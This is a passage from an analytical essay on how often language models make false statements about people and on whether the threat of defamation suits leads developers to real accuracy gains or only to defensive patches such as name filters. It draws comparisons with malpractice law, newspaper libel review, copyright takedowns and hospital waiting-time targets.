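The error rate exceeded 98% in all three models for papers with at most two citations, and fell steadily as citations rose. After Zhong and colleagues controlled for number of authors, year, field and title length, the odds of error fell by about 35% with each doubling of citations. Ten doublings, roughly the difference between 4 citations and 4,000, would lower the odds of error from 49:1 to about 2:3, reducing the error rate from 98% to about 40%.

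A legal motive seems unlikely here. Leaving a chemist's name off a paper rarely damages the chemist's reputation, and OpenAI, DeepSeek and Anthropic have surely not each prioritized highly cited papers for fear of being sued. A simpler explanation is that highly cited papers appear more often in the text that models learn from. Zhong and colleagues checked this in two large public collections of training text and found that mentions of a paper tended to rise with its citations.

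GPT-4o had often learned the names it failed to produce. When it chose from four lists of authors instead of writing its own, it picked the right one far more often than chance, even for the least cited papers, where its recognition score was 79% after correcting for guesses. So some errors about obscure subjects occur because the model fails to retrieve what it has learned, and methods that help it retrieve or look up information could reduce them.

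These rates overstate how often a chatbot errs in ordinary use, because the prompts did not let the models say they did not know, and the models could not search the web. The three models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) also date from 2025 or earlier.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested somewhat newer models on 2,925 questions about people, each involving two similar scientists. Each question gave a short biography that fit both scientists and one fact that ruled out one of them, and the model had to choose between them. A choice counted as correct if it matched the answer derived from the scientists' Wikipedia-linked profiles. Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for a version of DeepSeek V3.2 that does not reason before answering. Gemini had helped write the questions, which may have lowered its error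 rate.

Every model made fewer errors when at least one of the two scientists was in the top 1% by fame, which Hu and colleagues measured by page views, length and external links on Wikipedia. Models also made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous of the two, the opposite of what one might expect if they chose the famous name by default. Many mistakes were again failures to use information that the model had. Claude Sonnet 4.6 on its low-effort setting answered separate questions about both scientists correctly in 76% of cases, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those.

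Fame does not reduce every kind of error. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) had LLaMA-3-8B, a small open model, complete sentences about people and other subjects. They sorted its errors by whether the answer depended on the subject's name. To test this, they blocked the flow of information from the name to the end of the sentence and measured how much the model's prediction changed. If it changed a lot, the error came from something the model associated with the name, such as completing "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", a city that often appears near his name. If the prediction barely changed, the model was more or less guessing.

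| Model and test | Error rate for less prominent subjects | Error rate for more prominent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, authors of papers | Over 98% | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, authors of papers | Over 98% | 36.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, authors of papers | Over 98% | 16.9% |
| GPT-5.2 (high effort), pairs of scientists | 10.9% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (no reasoning), pairs of scientists | 38.4% | 27.8% |
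| LLaMA-3-8B, guesses unrelated to the name | 94% | 34% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, errors from association with the name | 1% | 14% |

For the authorship test, the columns compare the least and most cited papers. For the scientists, they compare questions that don't include someone in the top 1% by fame with questions that do. For LLaMA-3-8B, they compare the least-viewed and most-viewed of three groups of Wikipedia subjects.

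The last row matters for defamation because several of the accusations described earlier look like errors of association. Brian Hood was connected with a bribery scandal, and Mark Lemley had written about trade secrets. A model trained on a lot of text about a person has more material for a false but plausible accusation. Well-known people may therefore face fewer errors overall, but a larger share of those errors may draw on real events in their lives.

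These errors are also harder to remove. Cheang and colleagues trained the model to refuse when it was about to make a mistake while keeping its correct answers. After training, it refused in 82% of the cases of unrelated guesses but only 33% of the cases of errors of association, because its internal state during errors of association closely resembled its state during correct recall. If the same is true of larger models, a developer facing a complaint from a well-known person would struggle to train the model to refuse only when its answer would be false, and would have a technical reason as well as a financial one to block the name.

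To test whether the risk of a lawsuit affects error rates, a researcher would have to compare people who get similar coverage in the training data but differ in their power to sue. Dead scientists would be a useful comparison group, since defamation law generally does not protect them. If models made fewer damaging errors about living scientists than about dead ones with as much written about them, obscurity could not explain the difference.

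### Have errors about people fallen faster?

If the threat of defamation suits directs developers' work on accuracy, errors about people should fall faster than errors about everything else. Researchers can partly test this prediction with public data.

OpenAI has published results from two suitable tests in its system cards, the documents that describe how it evaluated a new model. PersonQA asks for publicly available facts about people, and SimpleQA asks about 4,000 short factual questions on many subjects. The system card for o3 and o4-mini, from April 2025, gives these hallucination rates and compares the two models with the older o1:

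| Model | PersonQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 16% | 44% |
| o3 | 33% | 51% |
| o4-mini | 48% | 79% |

Hallucinations about people doubled from o1 to o3, while those on general questions rose by about a sixth. The prediction requires the opposite. When OpenAI released o3, it had been defending itself against Mark Walters's lawsuit for nearly two years, so it had a reason to care about false statements about people, yet the new model made more of them. This counts against the idea that legal pressure had influenced how these models were trained.

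The PersonQA result does not count against the argument as a whole, because a filter outside the model, like the one for Hood's name, would not affect a test of the model itself. PersonQA also asks for ordinary facts, and a model could get more birthplaces wrong while inventing fewer crimes.

Other differences make the comparison weaker still:

- o3 attempted more claims than o1. It gave more correct answers on PersonQA (59% against 47%) as well as more false ones.
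- o4-mini is a smaller model and knows less about the world, which probably explains much of its poor result on both tests.
- The researchers who built SimpleQA selected questions that earlier models found difficult, so the higher rates in that column do not show that models are more careful about people.
- Some SimpleQA questions are themselves about people.
- The models answered without searching the web, which many users now let them do.

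The comparison covers three models from one company and ends in April 2025, several model generations ago. A proper test would repeat the two measurements for each later model and preferably score damaging claims about people separately from harmless ones.

### Pressures other than defamation

Developers might reduce the remaining errors anyway, because customers want correct answers. The news study offers some support for this. In February 2025 the BBC found significant problems in 51% of answers to its questions, and ASIS International puts the comparable figure in the later study at 37%. The 37% presumably covers only the BBC's part of the test, since the rate for all participants was 45%. It is hard to attribute an improvement of 14 percentage points in about eight months to fear of being sued, because most of the questions could not lead to a defamation suit. Competition could explain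 it, and so could embarrassment, since the BBC had published the first results and named the products.

General fixes can also take little work when reliable sources exist. When Hu and colleagues put the two scientists' profiles into the prompt, the error rate was zero in six of the eight model settings and 3.4% in the worst. A developer that adds good search to its product gets some of this benefit on every subject at once. The benefit is smaller in practice because the system has to find the right page first, and the assistants in the news study still misused the sources they cited.

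Commercial pressure also misses some false statements, because customers can punish only the errors they notice, and careless speech is by definition hard to notice. Of the 1.92 million papers that Zhong and colleagues collected, 37% had at most two citations. Few users ask about such papers, and even fewer could tell if the answer was wrong. If raters and customers also prefer assertive answers, as the experiments cited by Wachter and colleagues suggest, competition could favor models that hide their uncertainty. The threshold of about a third in the numerical model concerns whether customers notice enough errors to make general accuracy work worthwhile.

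Other areas of law cover some errors that defamation law misses. Product liability, for example, can cover wrong medical advice that injures someone. Wachter and colleagues examined a draft of the EU's revised Product Liability Directive and found that it covered software, but only for harms such as death, personal injury, property damage and data loss. Other harm could be compensated only if it resulted from one of these. The EU adopted the directive later in 2024, and it applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The European Commission has since withdrawn a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which might have covered some violations of fundamental rights. Product liability covers a patient who dies after taking a combination of drugs on a chatbot's advice, though the family would still have to prove that the advice caused the death. It doesn't cover harmless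 errors, such as giving a student the wrong date for a treaty.

Rules for particular professions go further because they can apply even when no one has been injured. Wachter and colleagues note that companies selling AI systems for medical use have to demonstrate that the systems are safe and clinically effective. This requirement usually does not apply to a general-purpose chatbot that answers the same questions, because its developer does not offer it as a medical product. Advertisers must describe their products accurately even if a model writes the copy, which gives them a reason to check it but puts no direct duty on the developer. Wachter and colleagues consider it unclear whether consumer law in general covers careless speech.

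Data protection law covers the widest range of errors about people. The EU's GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data accurate, whether or not a mistake harms anyone's reputation, so the privacy group noyb could complain about a wrong date of birth, which no defamation court would consider. The law does not protect the dead, however, and does not cover errors about drugs or treaties. OpenAI offered noyb only a block on certain prompts, so even a duty of accuracy that covers every fact about a person can lead to the same kind of patch as a threat to sue for libel.

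## The same pattern in medicine, newspapers and online platforms

Researchers have studied how doctors respond to the threat of lawsuits for decades, and have studied newspapers and websites less. Their findings help show whether institutions that fear lawsuits do better work or only protect themselves. English hospitals provide a contrast because the pressure on them came from government targets for waiting times.

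| Institution | Target | Proxy | Behaviour that serves the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| US doctors and hospitals | Safe, effective care | Risk of a malpractice claim | Ordering unneeded tests and avoiding risky patients |
| Newspapers | Accurate reporting | Risk of a libel claim | Cutting allegations that the paper could not prove in court |
| Online platforms | Removing infringing copies and leaving lawful material up | Risk of liability for users' uploads | Removing material without checking the complaint |
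| English hospitals | Prompt care | Reported waiting times | Keeping patients where their wait does not count |

### Few injured patients make a claim

A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice in the United States has to prove that the doctor fell short of professional standards and that this caused an injury for which a court can award damages. Almost any patient seriously injured by a careless doctor has a possible claim, so malpractice law covers a much larger share of medical errors than defamation law does of an AI system's falsehoods.

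Even so, few of these patients file claims. The Harvard Medical Practice Study reviewed 1984 hospital records from New York State. Among about 2.67 million discharged patients, Brennan, Leape and Laird (1991) estimated that medical care caused 98,609 injuries, 27,179 of them involving negligence. Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) then matched a random sample of 31,429 patients with statewide malpractice claim records. Of the 280 patients in the sample injured by negligence, eight had filed a claim. After weighting to represent the whole state, the estimated claim rate among patients injured by negligence was 1.53% (95% confidence interval 0 to 3.2%).

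New York had 3,570 malpractice claims, or one for every 7.6 negligent injuries. This ratio overstates the system's accuracy, because most claims in the sample concerned events that the reviewers did not classify as negligent injuries. If 1.53% of the 27,179 negligent injuries led to claims, those injuries would account for about 416 claims, or 12% of the total. The confidence interval for that share runs from zero to about a quarter.

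Claims outside the reviewers' definition were not necessarily baseless. Hyman and Silver (2005) argue in *The Poor State of Health Care Quality in the U.S.* that plaintiffs' lawyers screen cases carefully and that no academic study has found a significant volume of frivolous malpractice suits. But a doctor in New York could see colleagues face claims after careful work and none after careless work.

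Sage and Underhill (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, describe this as a problem of signal and noise. Liability deters negligence only if doctors believe that good care will keep them out of court. They add that doctors rarely base their beliefs about lawsuits on evidence, and instead form them from rumours, anecdotes and the price of insurance. *Defensive Medicine*, a review of the practice of giving or withholding care mainly to avoid lawsuits, offers some support. It reports that 68% of doctors in the five states with the highest malpractice risk said they practised defensive medicine, compared with 64% in the five states with the lowest.

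### What doctors do to avoid lawsuits

David Studdert and colleagues surveyed Pennsylvania doctors about defensive medicine in May 2003, according to Newswise's *Defensive Medicine Widespread Among Physicians in Specialties at High Risk of Lawsuits*. They distinguished two kinds. Assurance behaviour means providing extra care of little or no medical value, for instance to persuade a court that the doctor met the required standard. Avoidance behaviour means staying away from procedures or patients that seem likely to lead to a suit.

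The survey covered six specialties at high risk of claims, including emergency medicine, neurosurgery and obstetrics. Of the 824 doctors who replied, a response rate of 65%, 93% said they practised defensive medicine. Among those who described their most recent defensive act, 43% had used clinically unnecessary imaging. In the previous three years, 42% of respondents had restricted their practice, for example by giving up trauma surgery or avoiding patients who had complex problems or seemed litigious.

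These answers may exaggerate the problem. Malpractice insurance was unstable in Pennsylvania at the time, and many medical societies were campaigning for limits on lawsuits. The 93% could also include doctors who practise defensively only occasionally.

Avoidance resembles a name filter, because both lower legal risk by withdrawing a service. Assurance, such as ordering an unnecessary scan, is closer to the warning under a chat box, which may help in court without improving the answer. The scan costs far more than the warning, though it might occasionally help the patient. *Defensive Medicine* describes a case of epidural abscess, an infection near the spinal cord, in which legal caution made doctors more diligent, but it calls evidence of this benefit anecdotal.

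Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, a different work with the same main title, measured the care patients received. They used an unusual rule in the US Military Health System, under which active-duty service members cannot sue over negligent treatment at a military hospital. Their families can, and so can any patient the system sends to a civilian hospital.

Military and civilian hospitals differ in other ways too, so Frakes and Gruber accounted for those differences using patients who can sue in either place, such as service members' families. In an invented example, a hospital stay costs $9,000 on base and $10,000 off base for a service member, and $9,500 and $10,000 for a family member. The $500 gap for family members reflects differences between the hospitals. The gap for service members is $1,000, so the remaining $500, or 5% of the off-base cost, is the effect of immunity.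 A second comparison used the closure of hospitals on bases, which moved many service members from a place where they could not sue to one where they could.

NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary of the research, reports that immunity reduced inpatient care by about 5% in both comparisons. The records covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013. Patients who could not sue also had 22% less diagnostic testing. Frakes and Gruber found no harm in measures such as deaths and readmissions, although they describe their evidence as suggestive.

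The extra care therefore seems to have protected doctors more than patients. But service members are healthier than most patients, and military doctors are more likely than others to be salaried, which affects their reasons for ordering tests. A missed diagnosis can also harm a patient without causing a death or a readmission.

### Whether liability makes care better

*Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies of the link between liability risk and quality of care. The rows below add up to more than 37 because some studies measured several outcomes.

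| Outcome | Studies | Found no association | Found some association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of obstetric care, such as birth injuries | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths outside obstetrics | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as patient satisfaction | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies and concluded that greater liability, "at least in its current form", was not associated with better care. Sage and Underhill find the review convincing but raise two problems with the studies behind it. In 21 of them, the measure of liability risk included the number or cost of claims, or the price of insurance. Careless doctors attract more claims, so bad care could push these measures up and hide any benefit of liability. Other studies examined changes in state law, which doctors may not have known about. Including these studies could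 make liability look less effective than it is.

A newer review, *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026), reaches a similar conclusion from a larger body of evidence. It covers more than 100 findings, many of them on state caps on damages for pain and suffering. On balance, the caps reduced malpractice risk and the use of several kinds of care without worsening patients' outcomes. The review is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, and the Kentucky Hospital Association, which has an interest in the subject, funded the research.

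Some of the evidence fits the theory of defensive medicine poorly. Tests are the best-known form of defensive medicine, yet studies of whether legal reforms reduced testing had mixed results. For obstetric procedures such as caesarean sections, Courtemanche and Garuccio counted ten findings of a decrease after reforms, ten of an increase and 30 of no clear change. They warn that a finding of no clear change may only mean the study was too imprecise to detect an effect.

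Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found that liability does protect patients, since hospitals had more preventable adverse events after their states capped damages. An earlier version compared five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005 with states that did not, according to its abstract on the blog of Public Citizen, a US consumer group. Courtemanche and Garuccio include this result in their review but found more studies in which caps had no clear effect on quality.

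The results may be weak because most studies looked at the size of the penalty rather than what the law required. US courts generally judge a doctor by what other doctors customarily do, so a bigger award gives a doctor who already follows custom little reason to improve. *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2016) instead examines changes in the standard of care.

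Many states used to compare doctors with colleagues in the same area and later switched to a national standard. The switch raised the legal standard where local care had been poor and lowered it where local care had been good. In a 2015 draft of their study, Frakes and Jena found that quality rose substantially where the standard went up and did not fall where it went down. Caps on damages, which change the penalty but not the standard, had little effect.

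This finding is relevant to Walters v. OpenAI, in which Judge Cason gave OpenAI credit for being ahead of its industry. If developers respond as these doctors did, raising damages may achieve little as long as courts judge a developer's care by what other developers do. Courts might achieve more by requiring a practice that most developers neglect. One candidate is checking answers against their sources, which the Munich court suggested Google could have done.

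Under joint and several liability, a patient can collect the whole award from any one of several defendants, even one who was only slightly at fault. Courtemanche and Garuccio count six findings that obstetric care improved after states limited this rule, three findings of no clear effect and none of harm. This may be because each doctor or hospital then pays an amount closer to its own share of the fault.

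### How anaesthesia became safer

Hyman and Silver argue that malpractice claims made anaesthesia much safer. In the early 1980s US anaesthetists paid some of the highest insurance premiums in medicine, and in many areas they paid two to three times the average for all doctors. Anaesthetic injuries made up 3% of paid malpractice claims but 11% of the money paid. In April 1982 an ABC television programme warned that 6,000 people would die or suffer brain damage from anaesthesia, and for months afterwards patients asked before their operations whether anaesthesia was safe.

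The American Society of Anesthesiologists began a safety campaign in 1983. As part of it, researchers studied closed malpractice claims to learn how patients had been harmed. They hoped to identify the main sources of loss and prevent the injuries behind them, which should also lower premiums (Posner, 2001, *Closed Claims Project Shows Safety Evolution*). The claims and other medical records showed that human error caused an extremely large share of the injuries.

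The society then adopted what the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation describes as the first formal mandatory standards for monitoring patients during surgery. Anaesthetists also shortened trainees' hours and fitted safety devices to their machines. In Massachusetts, expensive claims over oxygen deprivation disappeared in 1988, when nearly all anaesthetists started monitoring patients' blood oxygen and exhaled carbon dioxide. Premiums fell by 20% for 320 anaesthetists in the state who followed the society's standards.

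Hyman and Silver report that between one in 10,000 and one in 20,000 anaesthetics once ended in death, and that the rate fell to one in 200,000 in about a decade. They also cite a study by Robert Lagasse (2002), which found a stable rate of about one in 13,000. Another commentator replies that safety did improve markedly, but anaesthetists now accept much frailer patients.

It is also hard to say how much of the improvement lawsuits caused. Ellison Pierce, who led the campaign, named malpractice claims and bad publicity as the two main pressures on the society. *The Evolution of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Movement in America* (2021) describes a safety crisis for patients and an insurance crisis for anaesthetists, and credits a small group of leaders with addressing both. Better monitoring equipment also helped. Lawsuits probably helped persuade a reluctant profession, since Pierce acknowledged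 that he and his colleagues had long known many of these deaths were preventable but had done little about them.

One hospital's response to a claim shows how a single case can lead to changes that protect later patients. A trainee accidentally turned off a patient's oxygen instead of the nitrous oxide, and the patient died. The hospital settled with the family and investigated. It found that the machine worked differently from its other machines and had no built-in alarm. The hospital withdrew it, replaced older models and made sure every machine would sound an alarm if the mixture of gases became unsafe.

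Any patient might suffer a severe injury and sue, so anaesthetists would have gained little from taking extra care only with likely plaintiffs. They also couldn't stop giving anaesthetics. Their best way to reduce claims was to make anaesthesia safer for everyone. This supports the earlier argument that a developer may have to improve its system generally if it cannot predict who will sue.

### How doctors differ from AI developers

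Patients who receive bad treatment can usually sue, but a user misled by an AI system's false statement about someone else can't sue for defamation, because that claim belongs to the person described. So even if malpractice suits improved all of medicine, that would mainly be evidence that defamation suits improve what AI systems say about people.

Errors are also harder for an AI developer to detect than for an anaesthetist, who has a monitor that warns when a patient's oxygen is falling. If OpenAI's expert in the Walters case was right, developers have no comparable real-time check.

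Other differences suggest that lawsuits could work better on AI developers than on doctors. A doctor's malpractice premium typically does not depend on their own record, as Frakes and Jena's draft notes, so a careless doctor may pay no more than a careful one. Sage and Underhill expect liability to do more good when it falls on hospitals, which can change how a whole system works. A developer that loses a defamation suit can make similar changes, because it controls the model, the filters and the search tools.

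Fear of lawsuits may discourage both doctors and AI developers from looking for their own errors. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine warned that the threat of malpractice suits discourages staff from disclosing mistakes. Hyman and Silver reply that no rigorous evidence supports this, and they put more blame on a professional culture that shames people who make mistakes. The worry is easier to justify when an AI makes false statements about public figures, who must prove actual malice to win a defamation suit. They have to show that the developer knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, and records of the developer's own error checks could help them do so.

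### Libel review in newspapers

Newspapers often have a lawyer read risky stories before publication. The lawyer asks who might sue, what readers would take the words to mean, and whether the paper could defend them in court. A fact-checker asks whether each statement is true. Both should catch a false accusation of fraud. But the lawyer has no reason to correct the date of a treaty, as the fact-checker would, and does have a reason to cut a true accusation if the sole witness refuses to testify.

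The prospect of legal review can improve reporting if it leads journalists to collect better documents. It can also make them drop stories about people known to sue. Counting the allegations a paper prints is not enough to tell which has happened.

*Defamation Law's Chilling Effect* (2004), by Chris Dent and Andrew Kenyon, compared Australian and US newspapers. Australian law was much harsher on publishers, who had to prove that a damaging allegation was true, while in the US a public figure who sued had to prove actual malice. US papers printed defamatory allegations considerably more often. This is evidence that strict libel law makes newspapers more cautious, though the two countries' papers also differ in their markets and traditions.

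The comparison cannot show that Australian papers were more accurate. Readers gained if the papers' lawyers removed mainly false allegations, but if the lawyers removed true ones just as often, the papers printed less and what remained was no more reliable. To find out, a researcher would need the drafts from before legal review and an independent check of the passages the lawyers cut.

An editor can send a story to a lawyer before publication, but a chatbot writes each answer when a user asks for it, so no lawyer can review it first. The closest equivalent would be an automatic check on answers that name a person or company. Like libel review, it would not catch errors that defame nobody.

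### Copyright notices on online platforms

US copyright law gives websites a reason to remove material when someone complains. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a site does not have to pay damages for its users' infringing uploads if it removes them promptly after a valid notice from the copyright owner and meets certain other conditions. Lawyers call this system notice and takedown. The user can object with a counter-notice, and the site can then restore the material unless the owner sues.

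A site that ignores a notice could lose its legal protection and face damages, while removing a lawful video will usually only annoy a user. So the safest policy for the site is to remove the material without checking the notice closely.

For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield interviewed platforms and copyright owners and examined a large sample of takedown notices, most of which came from automated systems. A substantial minority of the notices were questionable. In some, for example, the material to be removed did not match the copyrighted work listed. Some platforms admitted removing material even when they doubted the complaint, because they feared liability. Users rarely sent counter-notices.

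A complaint can be valid despite its flaws, so a questionable notice does not prove that a platform removed something lawful. The interviews are better evidence of over-removal, but they do not show how common it is.

AI developers have no comparable protection against defamation claims, and removing a falsehood from a model is harder than deleting a video from a website. But the imbalance is the same, since a user who is denied a true answer has no legal claim. If lawmakers gave developers immunity in return for acting on complaints about AI output, developers would probably block many accurate statements, especially about people who complain often.

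### Waiting-time targets in England

In the early 2000s the British government set targets for how quickly English hospitals and ambulance services should see patients. It published ratings of their performance, and managers who missed the targets could lose their jobs whether or not any patient sued.

Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood describe the results in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006). Reported waiting times improved greatly, but some organisations gamed the targets. Some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside the emergency department because the official wait began only when they came in. Some ambulance services altered their recorded response times. Bevan and Hood could not tell how much of the improvement was real, because nobody had audited the figures systematically.

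Gaming can therefore happen without a threat of litigation, whenever an organisation suffers for a bad number and can change the number without improving what it measures. Some of the behaviour that people blame on lawsuits would probably also appear under a regulator, including one that tested AI systems for accuracy.

Hospital waiting-time targets covered every patient in the queue, so a hospital that wanted to meet its target honestly had to treat ordinary patients sooner. Defamation suits, by contrast, reflect only falsehoods whose victims notice them and sue. But a plaintiff's lawyer wants to find the defendant's mistakes and can demand its documents, whereas hospitals largely reported their own waiting times.

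### What predicts gaming and what predicts improvement

Four kinds of institution are too few to establish a rule, and researchers may have studied them because their problems or successes were striking. The cases still suggest some conditions to look for.

Gaming is more likely when an organisation knows which cases will count against it. Hospitals knew when timing began, and a website knows which video a copyright owner wants removed. Doctors who avoid litigious patients act on the same idea, but they have to guess who will sue. Gaming is also more likely when an organisation is penalised for what it does but not for what it withholds. A newspaper, for example, cannot lose a libel case by leaving out a true story.

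Real improvement is more likely when nobody can tell in advance who will complain and when refusing the service is impractical. Both were true of anaesthesia. It also helps if a general remedy exists and decision-makers can afford it. Frakes and Jena's results suggest that a legal standard requiring more than the industry already does would help too.

Anaesthetists also used claims as evidence about what had gone wrong. An insurer or a professional body could do the same for AI by collecting complaints from many developers, working out why each falsehood arose, and testing whether the same fault produces errors about subjects nobody can sue over. A developer that only blocks the complainant's name doesn't learn what caused the falsehood or whether the same fault produces other errors.
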